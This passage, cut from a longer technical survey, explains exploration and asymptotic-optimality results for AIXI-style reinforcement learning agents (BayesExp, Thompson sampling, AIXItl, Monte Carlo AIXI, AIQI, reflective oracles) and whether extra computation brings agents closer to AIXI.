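If the discount function is computable, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal. For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the action "up" gives reward 1/2 while "down" gives 0. A policy that is about to go down three times in a row has a value of at most 0.9³ · 0.5, or about 0.36, while the optimal value is 0.5. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy must therefore stop doing this after some step T. Now let the environment change so that, after T, the third consecutive "down" gives reward 1, as does every further "down" in that run. The policy never receives this reward, so its value is at most 0.5, while the optimal value is now at least 0.9², or 0.81.

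No computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal. For any such policy, a variant of the environment used to prove AIXI incomputable gives reward 1 only for actions the policy would not take, so the policy's shortfall is 1 at every step.

The third limit applies to agents whose horizon grows in proportion to their age. If the reward at step t has weight 1/(t(t+1)), no policy, computable or not, is weakly asymptotically optimal. Half of the weight remaining at step t belongs to rewards from step 2t onwards. To check whether a long run of poor actions eventually leads to a reward, an agent may have to explore from step 1,000 to step 2,000, and again for a longer period later. Each such period lowers its average performance by a fixed amount, however old the agent is.

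For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter show that an incomputable, weakly asymptotically optimal policy exists in this class. It resembles AIXI with added exploration.

A growing horizon thus helps in ergodic Markov decision processes but can harm performance in other environments. The time needed to explore an ergodic process stays fixed as the horizon grows, whereas an arbitrary environment may contain something that takes a whole horizon to find. Weights of 1/t² satisfy the condition in Hutter's theorem, but they also make the horizon grow too fast for weak asymptotic optimality in the larger class of environments.

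All three proofs apply only to deterministic policies. Leike stresses this restriction for the first and third limits, and Lattimore and Hutter note that the second does not rule out a computable policy that makes random choices.

### BayesExp

Since AIXI fails by exploring too little, one remedy is to make it explore more. Lattimore did this in 2013 with an agent called BayesExp, which switches between AIXI's policy and a policy that seeks information instead of reward. It uses a series of tolerances ε₁, ε₂, … that shrink towards zero, and proceeds as follows:

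1. At step t, it calculates the effective horizon H for the tolerance εₜ.
2. It calculates the largest information gain that any policy can expect over the next H steps. The information gain is the decrease in the entropy of the posterior weights.
3. If this gain is above εₜ, it follows the policy with the largest expected gain for all H steps.
4. Otherwise, it takes one action that AIXI would take.
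5. It returns to the first instruction.

In the earlier example of a lever that the agent can test and leave, the environments have relative weights of 1/9 and 8/9. The entropy of these weights is 0.50 bits, and a test reduces it to zero. With γ = 0.9, AIXI never tests the lever, but BayesExp does once εₜ is below 0.5. Random noise doesn't cause BayesExp to explore, because tossing a coin known to be fair leaves the environments' weights unchanged.

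BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon H never shrinks and H/εₜ grows more slowly than t, where εₜ is the exploration tolerance at time t. Suitable tolerances exist whenever the horizon grows more slowly than t. The condition ensures that the share of time spent exploring tends to zero, even though smaller tolerances allow more exploration. As a rough illustration, an agent whose prior has 10 bits of entropy can expect at most 100 exploration phases that each gain 0.1 bits of information. With γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, each phase lasts 22 steps, so the agent expects to explore for at most 2,200 steps.

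Each exploration phase has to last for a whole effective horizon, because an agent that always gave up after two "downs" would never find a reward that requires three. Exploring for this long also prevents BayesExp from being strongly asymptotically optimal, since its value drops whenever it begins a phase that sacrifices reward.

Leike and Hutter place BayesExp in Δ⁰₃ because it relies on exactly optimal policies, but they also construct a limit computable (Δ⁰₂) agent based on it that is still weakly asymptotically optimal. By the second limit above, no computable deterministic agent has this guarantee, so Δ⁰₂ is the lowest possible level for such an agent.

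### Thompson sampling

An agent using Thompson sampling explores without calculating how much it will learn. The method dates from 1933 and was first used for choosing between options with unknown payoffs. In Leike's version for general environments, the agent draws one environment from its posterior, acts optimally for that environment for one effective horizon, then updates the posterior and draws again.

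In the lever example, the agent draws "pays" with probability 1/9 each time, so it takes nine draws on average before it tests the lever. In general, a drawn environment can overestimate or underestimate the reward available in the true one. If it overestimates, the agent receives less reward than expected, and that environment loses weight. If it underestimates, the agent may see nothing that contradicts it. But when the agent later draws a more accurate environment, it earns more than was possible in the pessimistic one, which then loses weight.

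Leike proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning its expected shortfall at step t approaches zero in every environment of the class. Unlike the result for BayesExp, this result requires no condition on the discount function. It doesn't contradict the third limit, because Thompson sampling chooses at random. Asymptotic optimality in mean and weak asymptotic optimality don't imply each other, and Leike leaves open whether Thompson sampling is also weakly asymptotically optimal.

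The agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal. In Leike's counterexample, β gives reward 1/2, while taking α twice in a row gives up reward but may open a path to higher reward. For every time step, the class contains an environment in which the path opens at that step, so the agent never stops checking. Each time it takes the first α, it is already committed to the second. With γ = 0.9, its value at that moment is at least 0.045 below the optimum, and this happens infinitely often.

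Sunehag and Hutter use optimism instead of random draws. An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis that its observations still allow, so it would try the risky lever because the lever might give a high reward. In a finite class of environments, their agent eventually acts optimally at every step, because it can have only finitely many overly favourable hypotheses to rule out. The class in Leike's example always contains another.

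### A strongly optimal agent

In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) present an agent called the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. The more it expects exploration to reduce its uncertainty about the environment, the more likely it is to explore. They prove that its value approaches the optimal value with probability 1 in all computable probabilistic environments if its horizon is bounded.

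This result is compatible with Lattimore and Hutter's first limit because the impossibility proof requires a deterministic policy, and the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner explores at random. The two results appear to conflict because deterministic environments are a special case of probabilistic ones, and geometric discounting has a bounded horizon.

A simpler rule than theirs shows the effect of random exploration. In the environment with "up" and "down", the agent goes down at step t with probability 1/∛t, independently at each step, until it finds a reward of 1. If there is no such reward, its shortfall is at most half this probability, which is 0.05 at step 1,000 and 0.005 at step 1,000,000. The probability of three "downs" in a row from step t is about 1/t. The sum of these probabilities is infinite, so with probability 1 the agent keeps trying the combination until it finds the hidden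 reward, whatever T is.

A deterministic policy that is about to go down three times is certain to incur the whole loss, so its value falls. The random agent has only a small chance of going down next, even if it has just gone down twice, so its value stays close to the optimum throughout. The rule would not work if the required number of consecutive downward moves grew too quickly with time, because long runs would become too rare. Leike had already expected that Thompson sampling could become strongly asymptotically optimal if it sampled a new environment at every step and the discount function satisfied strong assumptions.

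### Optimal in a trap

These guarantees are weaker than they sound, because an agent stuck in a trap has a shortfall of zero. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as apparently unavoidable when an agent learns in an environment with traps.

Asymptotic optimality can require an agent to enter a trap. This happens in the two-lever example if pulling the risky lever is irreversible. If the risky lever gives reward, an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually pull it, because otherwise its shortfall stays at 0.4. But the agent's history before that pull is the same whether or not the lever gives reward, so it must also pull the lever in the environment where it never does. There it gets 0 forever instead of 0.5. Its shortfall is zero after the pull, because no later action can get it more reward.

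The agent's beliefs don't affect this requirement. With relative weights of 1/3 on the lever giving reward and 2/3 on it never doing so, BayesExp pulls it once εₜ is below 0.92, even though under those weights the pull has a value of 0.3 and the safe lever 0.5. If the odds against the lever were a million to one, an asymptotically optimal agent would still have to pull it eventually. Leike, in a formulation he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord, concludes that in such classes an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal.

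Regret includes this damage because it counts lost reward from the start. In the pair of environments with swapped effects, one wrong action leads to a regret of m after m steps. Leike proves that if an agent is asymptotically optimal in mean and the environment is recoverable, its regret per step approaches zero. An environment is recoverable if the best value still available after t steps of the worst behaviour approaches the best value available after t steps of optimal behaviour. The result also requires that the discount weights are positive and never increase, and that the effective horizon grows more slowly than time.

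Geometric discounting makes recoverability a strong assumption. If it takes 10 steps without reward to repair a mistake, an agent with γ = 0.9 loses 65 per cent of its remaining value, however old it is. For an agent with a growing horizon, the fraction lost over the same 10 steps shrinks with time. Leike gives e^(−√t)/√t as an example of discount weights whose horizon grows, but not too fast.

Asymptotic optimality also does not depend on how an agent performs over any finite period. An agent could earn nothing for a million steps, then start Thompson sampling, and still be asymptotically optimal. Geometric discounting puts most of the weight on early steps, so a guarantee about the distant future covers rewards that had almost no weight at the start. Leike notes this conflict and would prefer finite-time guarantees, but finds them impossible in such a general setting without further assumptions.

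### The Bayesian reply

A defender of AIXI can answer that the agent makes no mistake when it stops exploring. AIXI explores when it expects to gain more reward than it loses by exploring, as it did when the program for "pays" had 4 bits. It refuses when it expects to lose more than it would gain.

Leike describes a case in which added exploration is wasteful. An agent has 1,000 pulls on a set of 1,001 levers. The first lever gives a reward of 0.99, one of the others gives 1, and the rest give 0. The agent considers all positions of the best lever equally likely. A Bayesian agent stays with the first lever and loses 10 in total compared with always pulling the best one. An agent that uses Thompson sampling and samples a new hypothesis from its posterior after each pull needs about 500 attempts to find the best lever, and loses about 500.

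The strength of this defence depends on the prior. For the 1,001 levers, equal weights are a reasonable description of what the agent knows. But AIXI's weights depend on a reference machine, and a dogmatic agent that stays at a lever worth 0.02 also acts correctly by its own weights. Someone with good reasons for a prior can accept AIXI's refusal to explore if the agent may face irreversible mistakes. The case for added exploration is much stronger when the prior is arbitrary and mistakes are easy to repair.

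At the beginning of an agent's life, the two approaches can be almost the same. Since ξ belongs to its own class, we can give it a weight of 0.99 in Thompson sampling. Leike notes that its posterior weight then stays the same, so the agent acts like AIXI after 99 per cent of its draws. If γ = 0.9 and the first draw lasts 44 steps, the agent's value in ξ at the start is within 0.02 of AIXI's. The agent is still asymptotically optimal in mean. If the risky lever never gives a reward, the agent will eventually pull it anyway, though probably much later.

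## What can be computed or tested in AIXI's place

Nobody can run AIXI, so researchers have designed other agents to take its place. These agents differ from AIXI in their prior, their planning method or the policies they compete with, and few of AIXI's guarantees carry over to them unchanged.

### AIXItl

The simplest way to make AIXI computable is to shrink its mixture. In 2000, Hutter considered a mixture of only those environments whose programs have at most l bits and run for at most time t. Planning with this mixture takes about 2^l times as long as an AIMU agent takes to search every possible future in one of these environments. Hutter later dismissed the result as practically useless. In chess, it guarantees only that the agent is as good as any brute-force player that runs in a reasonable time, and such players are very poor.

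His alternative, AIXItl, compares policies instead of environments. Each candidate is a program that prints an action and a rating at every step. The rating estimates the program's value in ξ if it stays in control from then on, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest rating. A worthless program could win every time by printing a huge rating, so Hutter admits only programs whose rating never exceeds their true value in ξ after any history. No algorithm can decide this for every program, so AIXItl demands a proof. It works as follows:

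1. Go through all strings of up to l_P bits and pick out the valid proofs, in some fixed formal system, that a particular program never overstates its value.
2. Keep the programs that these proofs are about, except those longer than l bits.
3. Give every remaining program the history so far and run it for at most time t. If it doesn't finish, set its rating to 0.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest rating.
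5. Receive the next percept and return to instruction 3.

All programs receive the actual history as input, including those that would have acted differently, because a program that was not selected earlier may produce the best plan later.

*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* gives a running time of order l_P² · 2^(l_P) for the proof search, which happens only once, and of order 2^l · t for each action after that. If l is 100 bits, the length of about 12 characters of text, and t is one second, a computer that ran the programs one after another could need 10³⁰ seconds per action, about three trillion times the age of the universe.

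AIXItl is optimal in the sense that, after every history, it acts on a rating at least as high as that of any program that has at most l bits, runs within time t and has a proof of at most l_P bits. The comparison excludes even an excellent chess program if it lacks such a proof. The program with the highest rating also need not have the highest value. If one program has value 0.8 but outputs a rating of 0.3, and another has value 0.5 and outputs a rating of 0.45, AIXItl follows the second.

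The ratings don't limit AIXItl's own losses either, because it may switch programs at every step. Suppose ξ is practically certain that one lever gives a reward of 0.5 at every pull, while another gives nothing for five pulls in a row and then a reward of 1 forever, with the count starting again if the agent lets go. With γ = 0.9, a program that persists with the second lever is worth 0.59 at the start. Since underrating is allowed, it may print a rating of 0.58 before the first pull and 0 after it. A program that always pulls the first lever prints 0.49. If no other program has a higher rating, AIXItl pulls the second lever once, switches to the first, and repeats this forever. Its value is about 0.24, less than half the value of following either program alone.

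Hutter describes programs that approximate the optimal value in ξ from below for a fixed time and then print the best result so far. These programs provably never overstate their value. For any given history, the highest rating therefore approaches the optimal value as the limits l, t and l_P grow, and so does the value of the chosen action if the formal system proves nothing false. But the limits needed for a given accuracy depend on the history, and no fixed limits suffice for every history.

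With fixed time and length limits, AIXItl is a computable deterministic policy, so it earns no reward in an environment that rewards an agent only for departing from that policy. AIXI would eventually depart from it. AIXItl also uses AIXI's full mixture ξ to define its ratings, so, like AIXI, it depends on the choice of reference machine.

### Monte Carlo AIXI

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) replaces AIXI's mixture over all programs with a mixture over context trees, and expectimax with sampled planning. Veness and colleagues describe the result as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI.

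A context tree predicts the next bit from the last few bits. It might branch on the last bit and, if that bit was 1, branch again on the one before it. Each path ends in a leaf with its own estimate of the probability that the next bit is 1. After a zeros and b ones in that context, the estimate is (b + 1/2)/(a + b + 1), so three ones and one zero give 0.7. To use such trees for an agent, Veness and colleagues encode actions and percepts as bits. The action bits form part of the context, but the trees predict only the percept bits.

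Each tree uses at most the last D bits. A tree whose description has k bits gets prior weight 2^(−k), so small trees get more weight. With D = 2 there are five trees. The one that ignores the context has weight 1/2 and the other four have weight 1/8 each, for a total of 1. The number of trees grows quickly with D, reaching 458,330 at D = 5, but an algorithm called context tree weighting avoids going through them individually. For each possible context, it stores the average of two probabilities, one for trees that stop there and one for trees that use at least one more bit. A new bit affects only the contexts that match the bits just before it, so each update takes time proportional to D.

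The agent plans by simulating possible futures up to a fixed horizon. In each simulation, it draws percepts at random from the tree mixture and chooses the action with the highest total of average reward in earlier simulations and a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Suppose the simulations have passed through a history 100 times. They took action α 80 times with an average of 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, and action β 20 times with an average of 0.5. With the constant in the bonus set to 1, the bonuses are √(ln 100/80) = 0.24 and √(ln 100/20) = 0.48. The totals are 0.84 for α and 0.98 for β, so the next simulation tries β. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the best average. As the number of simulations grows, the estimated values converge to the expectimax values, and the probability of choosing a worse action goes to zero.

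Veness and colleagues report encouraging results on various tasks with chance and hidden information. Kim and Lee (2026) later reused three of the tasks in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, and note that the agent can play them optimally, though with orders of magnitude more computation than they gave it. Neural networks have long since overtaken this design, and *From AGI to ASI* concedes that the theory of AIXI is arguably not the main driver of modern AI.

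The approximation targets a form of AIMU instead of AIXI. In every tree, the probabilities of the two possible next bits add up to 1, and so do the prior weights of the trees. There are finitely many trees, and a program can calculate all their probabilities exactly, so the mixture is a computable measure. An optimal policy for this mixture is AIMU with the mixture as μ, and with μ read as a description of the agent's uncertainty. No probability is missing, so it makes no difference how we interpret the end of an environment, and a program can calculate optimal values with a known error bound. With unlimited simulations, the agent approaches this AIMU, up to its horizon, and gets no closer to AIXI after that.

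*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter account of the same agent, states that AIXI's generality "can be largely preserved". The agent does learn different games without being told their rules, but its tree mixture cannot learn some simple sequences, such as the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on written one after another. A short program prints this sequence, so a predictor using Solomonoff's prior makes only finitely many errors on it. In the long run, however, every block of a given length appears equally often, so the last D bits don't help predict the next one. The probability that the tree mixture assigns to the next bit therefore approaches 1/2, however large D is.

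The remaining guarantee covers environments that some tree describes well. Veness and colleagues prove that, for every model ρ in the mixture, the expected sum of squared prediction errors is at most −ln w(ρ) plus a measure of how badly ρ fits the true environment. If percepts are single bits and the true environment is a tree with eight leaves, the bound over a million steps is about 70, so the average squared error is tiny. For the sequence of binary numbers, the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, so it gives no guarantee about the average squared error.

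### AIQI

AIXI, AIXItl and Monte Carlo AIXI all use a model of the environment. Many practical learning algorithms are "model-free", meaning they learn which actions lead to high reward without learning to predict what will happen next. Kim and Lee present AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction) as the first model-free agent with a proof of near-optimality in general environments.

AIQI predicts the return from each available action. The return is the discounted sum of the next H rewards, rounded down to a multiple of 1/M. AIQI takes the action with the highest expected return, except that with probability τ it picks an action at random. Its prior gives positive weights to predictors of returns rather than to environments.

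A return is complete only after H steps, so the most recent returns are never available as data. AIQI therefore uses N separate predictors, where N is at least H. The first handles steps 1, 1 + N, 1 + 2N and so on, and the second handles steps 2, 2 + N, 2 + 2N and so on. Each predictor's previous return is complete before that predictor is used again.

Kim and Lee prove that, for any ε > 0, AIQI can be configured so that, with probability 1, its shortfall is at most ε at all sufficiently late steps. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, their conditions allow τ = 0.001, M = 1,000, H = 66 and N = 104. The result extends to discount weights that fall faster than geometric ones, but not to agents whose horizon keeps growing. For ε below 1/4, no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can eventually keep its shortfall within ε in all deterministic computable environments.

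The proof has to deal with a circularity, because AIQI judges an action by the return it predicts if it then acts as usual. A good first action may look bad because AIQI would waste the opportunity it creates. Random exploration gives every short detour some probability, so AIQI's predictions eventually become accurate even along detours it rarely takes. At each point of such a detour, its action is nearly the best, given how it will act later. Kim and Lee chain these statements over N − H + 1 steps, after which discounting makes the remaining rewards unimportant.

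The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. With the settings above and two actions, the proof requires the total variation distance between the predicted and true futures to fall to about 10⁻¹²⁹, because a particular detour of 39 random actions is so improbable. The agent may do well much earlier, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

AIQI's value in ξ also eventually comes within ε of AIXI's from the same history, whatever positive weights define ξ, even those of a dogmatic mixture. AIQI eventually departs from the favoured policy, and the next percepts show whether the threat of hell was real. AIXI has the best value in ξ from the first step, whereas AIQI approaches it only after exploring, which may have lost it reward. Even if a single pull of the risky lever can't be undone and the lever never gives a reward, AIQI pulls it at random after about 2,000 steps on average.

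AIQI also lacks a counterpart to Hutter's theorem on self-optimising policies, which applies to AIXI even when another player produced the history, as Kim and Lee show. Suppose that in each episode of a task the agent gets a reward of 1 for taking action α at every step, 0 for starting with α and then doing anything else, and 0.2 for starting with another action. AIQI learns from the record of a player that often starts with α but completes the run only one time in ten. Starting with α earns 0.1 on average in that record, so AIQI learns to avoid it. AIXI can plan with a model of the rules, so it need not assume that it will continue as the other player did.

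Kim and Lee also compared a computable version of AIQI, which uses context trees, with Monte Carlo AIXI. The tasks were rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit, a poker game with three cards, and finding a goal on a 4 × 4 grid. Over eight runs per task, AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time, mainly because it doesn't simulate futures. It had up to 100,000 steps in each task, while Monte Carlo AIXI stopped at 10,000. To save time on the grid, Kim and Lee also reduced the number of simulations Monte Carlo AIXI ran. The results support AIQI as the more computationally efficient method on small tasks.

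The results from the two games don't test the theorem, because its guarantee is trivially true there. The returns had only nine possible values, and with M = 9 the theorem's conditions require ε to be above 1.1, but no shortfall can exceed 1.

### The grain of truth

Most of these theorems assume that the agent's prior gives positive weight to the true environment. In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this condition a grain of truth. It is hard to meet when the environment contains other agents of the same kind.

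Suppose that agent A chooses every percept of an AIXI agent B and observes B's actions. A's environment always responds, so it is a measure. If it were lower semicomputable, it would be computable, and a program could calculate B's action after every history B can reach. The proof that AIXI is incomputable rules this out. A's environment is therefore outside AIXI's class, and if A is also an AIXI agent, neither dominance nor on-policy convergence applies to it. (An environment that contains AIXI but hides all effects of its actions can still be computable.)

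If AIXI is added to the class, the larger class has a new optimal agent, which may again be outside it, so this doesn't solve the problem. AIQI has a similar difficulty even when it is the only agent. Its prior must include the true distribution of its own returns, but that distribution depends on its actions, which depend on the prior.

In 2016 Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein solved the problem with reflective oracles, which may answer at random when the probability in question equals the threshold. Such oracles could not exist if they always had to give a definite answer. For example, a program can ask the oracle whether the program itself prints 1 with probability above 1/2, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half of the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, where a random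 answer is allowed.

An agent that compares its actions by querying the oracle is a program that uses the oracle, as is any environment made up of such agents, so they can all belong to one class. In matching pennies, one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ. Two such agents who understand each other can both toss a fair coin, whereas two deterministic players could never predict each other correctly.

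This solution requires all the agents to consult the same oracle, and no reflective oracle powerful enough for this purpose is computable. The 2016 work showed that one can be limit computable, and Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues extended the limit computable approach to a wider range of games in 2025. A grain of truth also doesn't make an agent explore, so a dogmatic prior remains as harmful as before. Agents that use Thompson sampling do better. In an unknown computable environment with several agents, they approach a state in which none could gain more than ε by changing its policy alone. Kim and Lee prove a similar result for AIQI agents, again provided each has a grain of truth.

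### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* drops the assumption that an agent stands outside its environment. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes, including their own policies, and predict their own actions along with their percepts. Their prior over universes is a version of Solomonoff's prior, and reflective oracles again ensure that it contains a grain of truth.

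An agent's action can then be evidence about what other agents will do. Suppose that two copies of a program each choose whether to cooperate. They get 0.6 each if both cooperate and 0.2 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 1. An AIXI-style agent treats its action as an input that has no bearing on the other's simultaneous choice. It therefore defects, since defecting gives it more whatever the other does. An embedded agent that expects its copy to make the same choice with probability 0.9 values cooperation at 0.9 · 0.6 = 0.54 and defection at 0.9 · 0.2 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.28, so it cooperates, as it would for any probability above 5/7.

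The paper argues that such expectations follow from a preference for simple universes, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. It proves that its agents approach a state in which each agent's policy is within ε of the best response to its own beliefs. Those beliefs include correlations between the agent's action and the actions of others, and may be wrong about actions the agent never takes. The guarantee therefore depends on the prior, as AIXI's does. The paper also defines value differently from AIXI, so its agents can't be used to approximate AIXI where the two definitions disagree.

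### Does more computation lead to AIXI?

*From AGI to ASI* notes that approximations to AIXI are "guaranteed to improve with more compute and runtime". It takes this as a sign that intelligence, as measured by the Legg–Hutter score, lies on a continuous scale and can increase with better computers and algorithms. It adds that brute-force versions would need very rapidly growing resources to improve steadily.

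The claim has a sound basis, since ε-optimal AIXI is limit computable. But only the lower bound on the value improves steadily, not the actions, and the same is true of AIXItl as its limits increase. In the example with the lever that needs five pulls, suppose smaller limits admit only the program that always pulls the first lever, so AIXItl gets 0.5 per step. Larger limits also admit the second program, which raises the highest rating from 0.49 to 0.58 but lowers AIXItl's actual value to 0.24.

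It is also impossible to compute how far an estimate of ξ is from the true value. An algorithm that approximates ξ has found some programs that produce the agent's history, while others are still running and have printed nothing. Suppose that a random input makes the reference machine run forever without printing anything with probability 1/1,000, and that ξ gives the history so far a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The programs that never print anything then have about 10²⁷ times the weight of all the programs that produce the history. If even a tiny share of them were to print the history, they could reverse the agent's choice. An algorithm may be able to prove that some of them never will, but no algorithm can prove this for all of them. The true value may therefore be almost equal to the current estimate or far above it, and more computation doesn't produce an error bound that is certain to shrink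 to zero.

A benchmark can compare agents with one another on its tasks, but it can't measure their distance from AIXI unless someone has fixed the reference machine and calculated AIXI's score, which no program can do with a known error bound. *From AGI to ASI* says that a specialised system, such as a large neural network, may beat AIXI on a particular set of tasks, but that AIXI must win eventually as the set becomes broader. Any benchmark, however, has finitely many tasks. If they are computable, some universal mixture gives them 99 per cent of its weight, in the same proportions as the benchmark does. An agent with the best possible average on the benchmark is then within 0.01 of AIXI's score under that mixture, even if it fails at everything else.

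*From AGI to ASI* suggests that training a large network to predict vast amounts of data approximates universal prediction, and that adding planning would then approximate AIXI. Researchers can measure whether a larger network predicts new data better than a smaller one, but not how much better Solomonoff's prior would have done.

When a substitute for AIXI uses a computable prior, its performance can in principle be checked against the optimum. In a small enough task, a program can calculate AIMU's value for the tree mixture to three decimals and compare it with the value that the sampled planner achieves in the same mixture. If Monte Carlo AIXI reaches the optimum in three-card poker, this shows that context trees and sampling suit that game. Neither success nor failure would test AIXI's optimality in ξ, which is true by definition.
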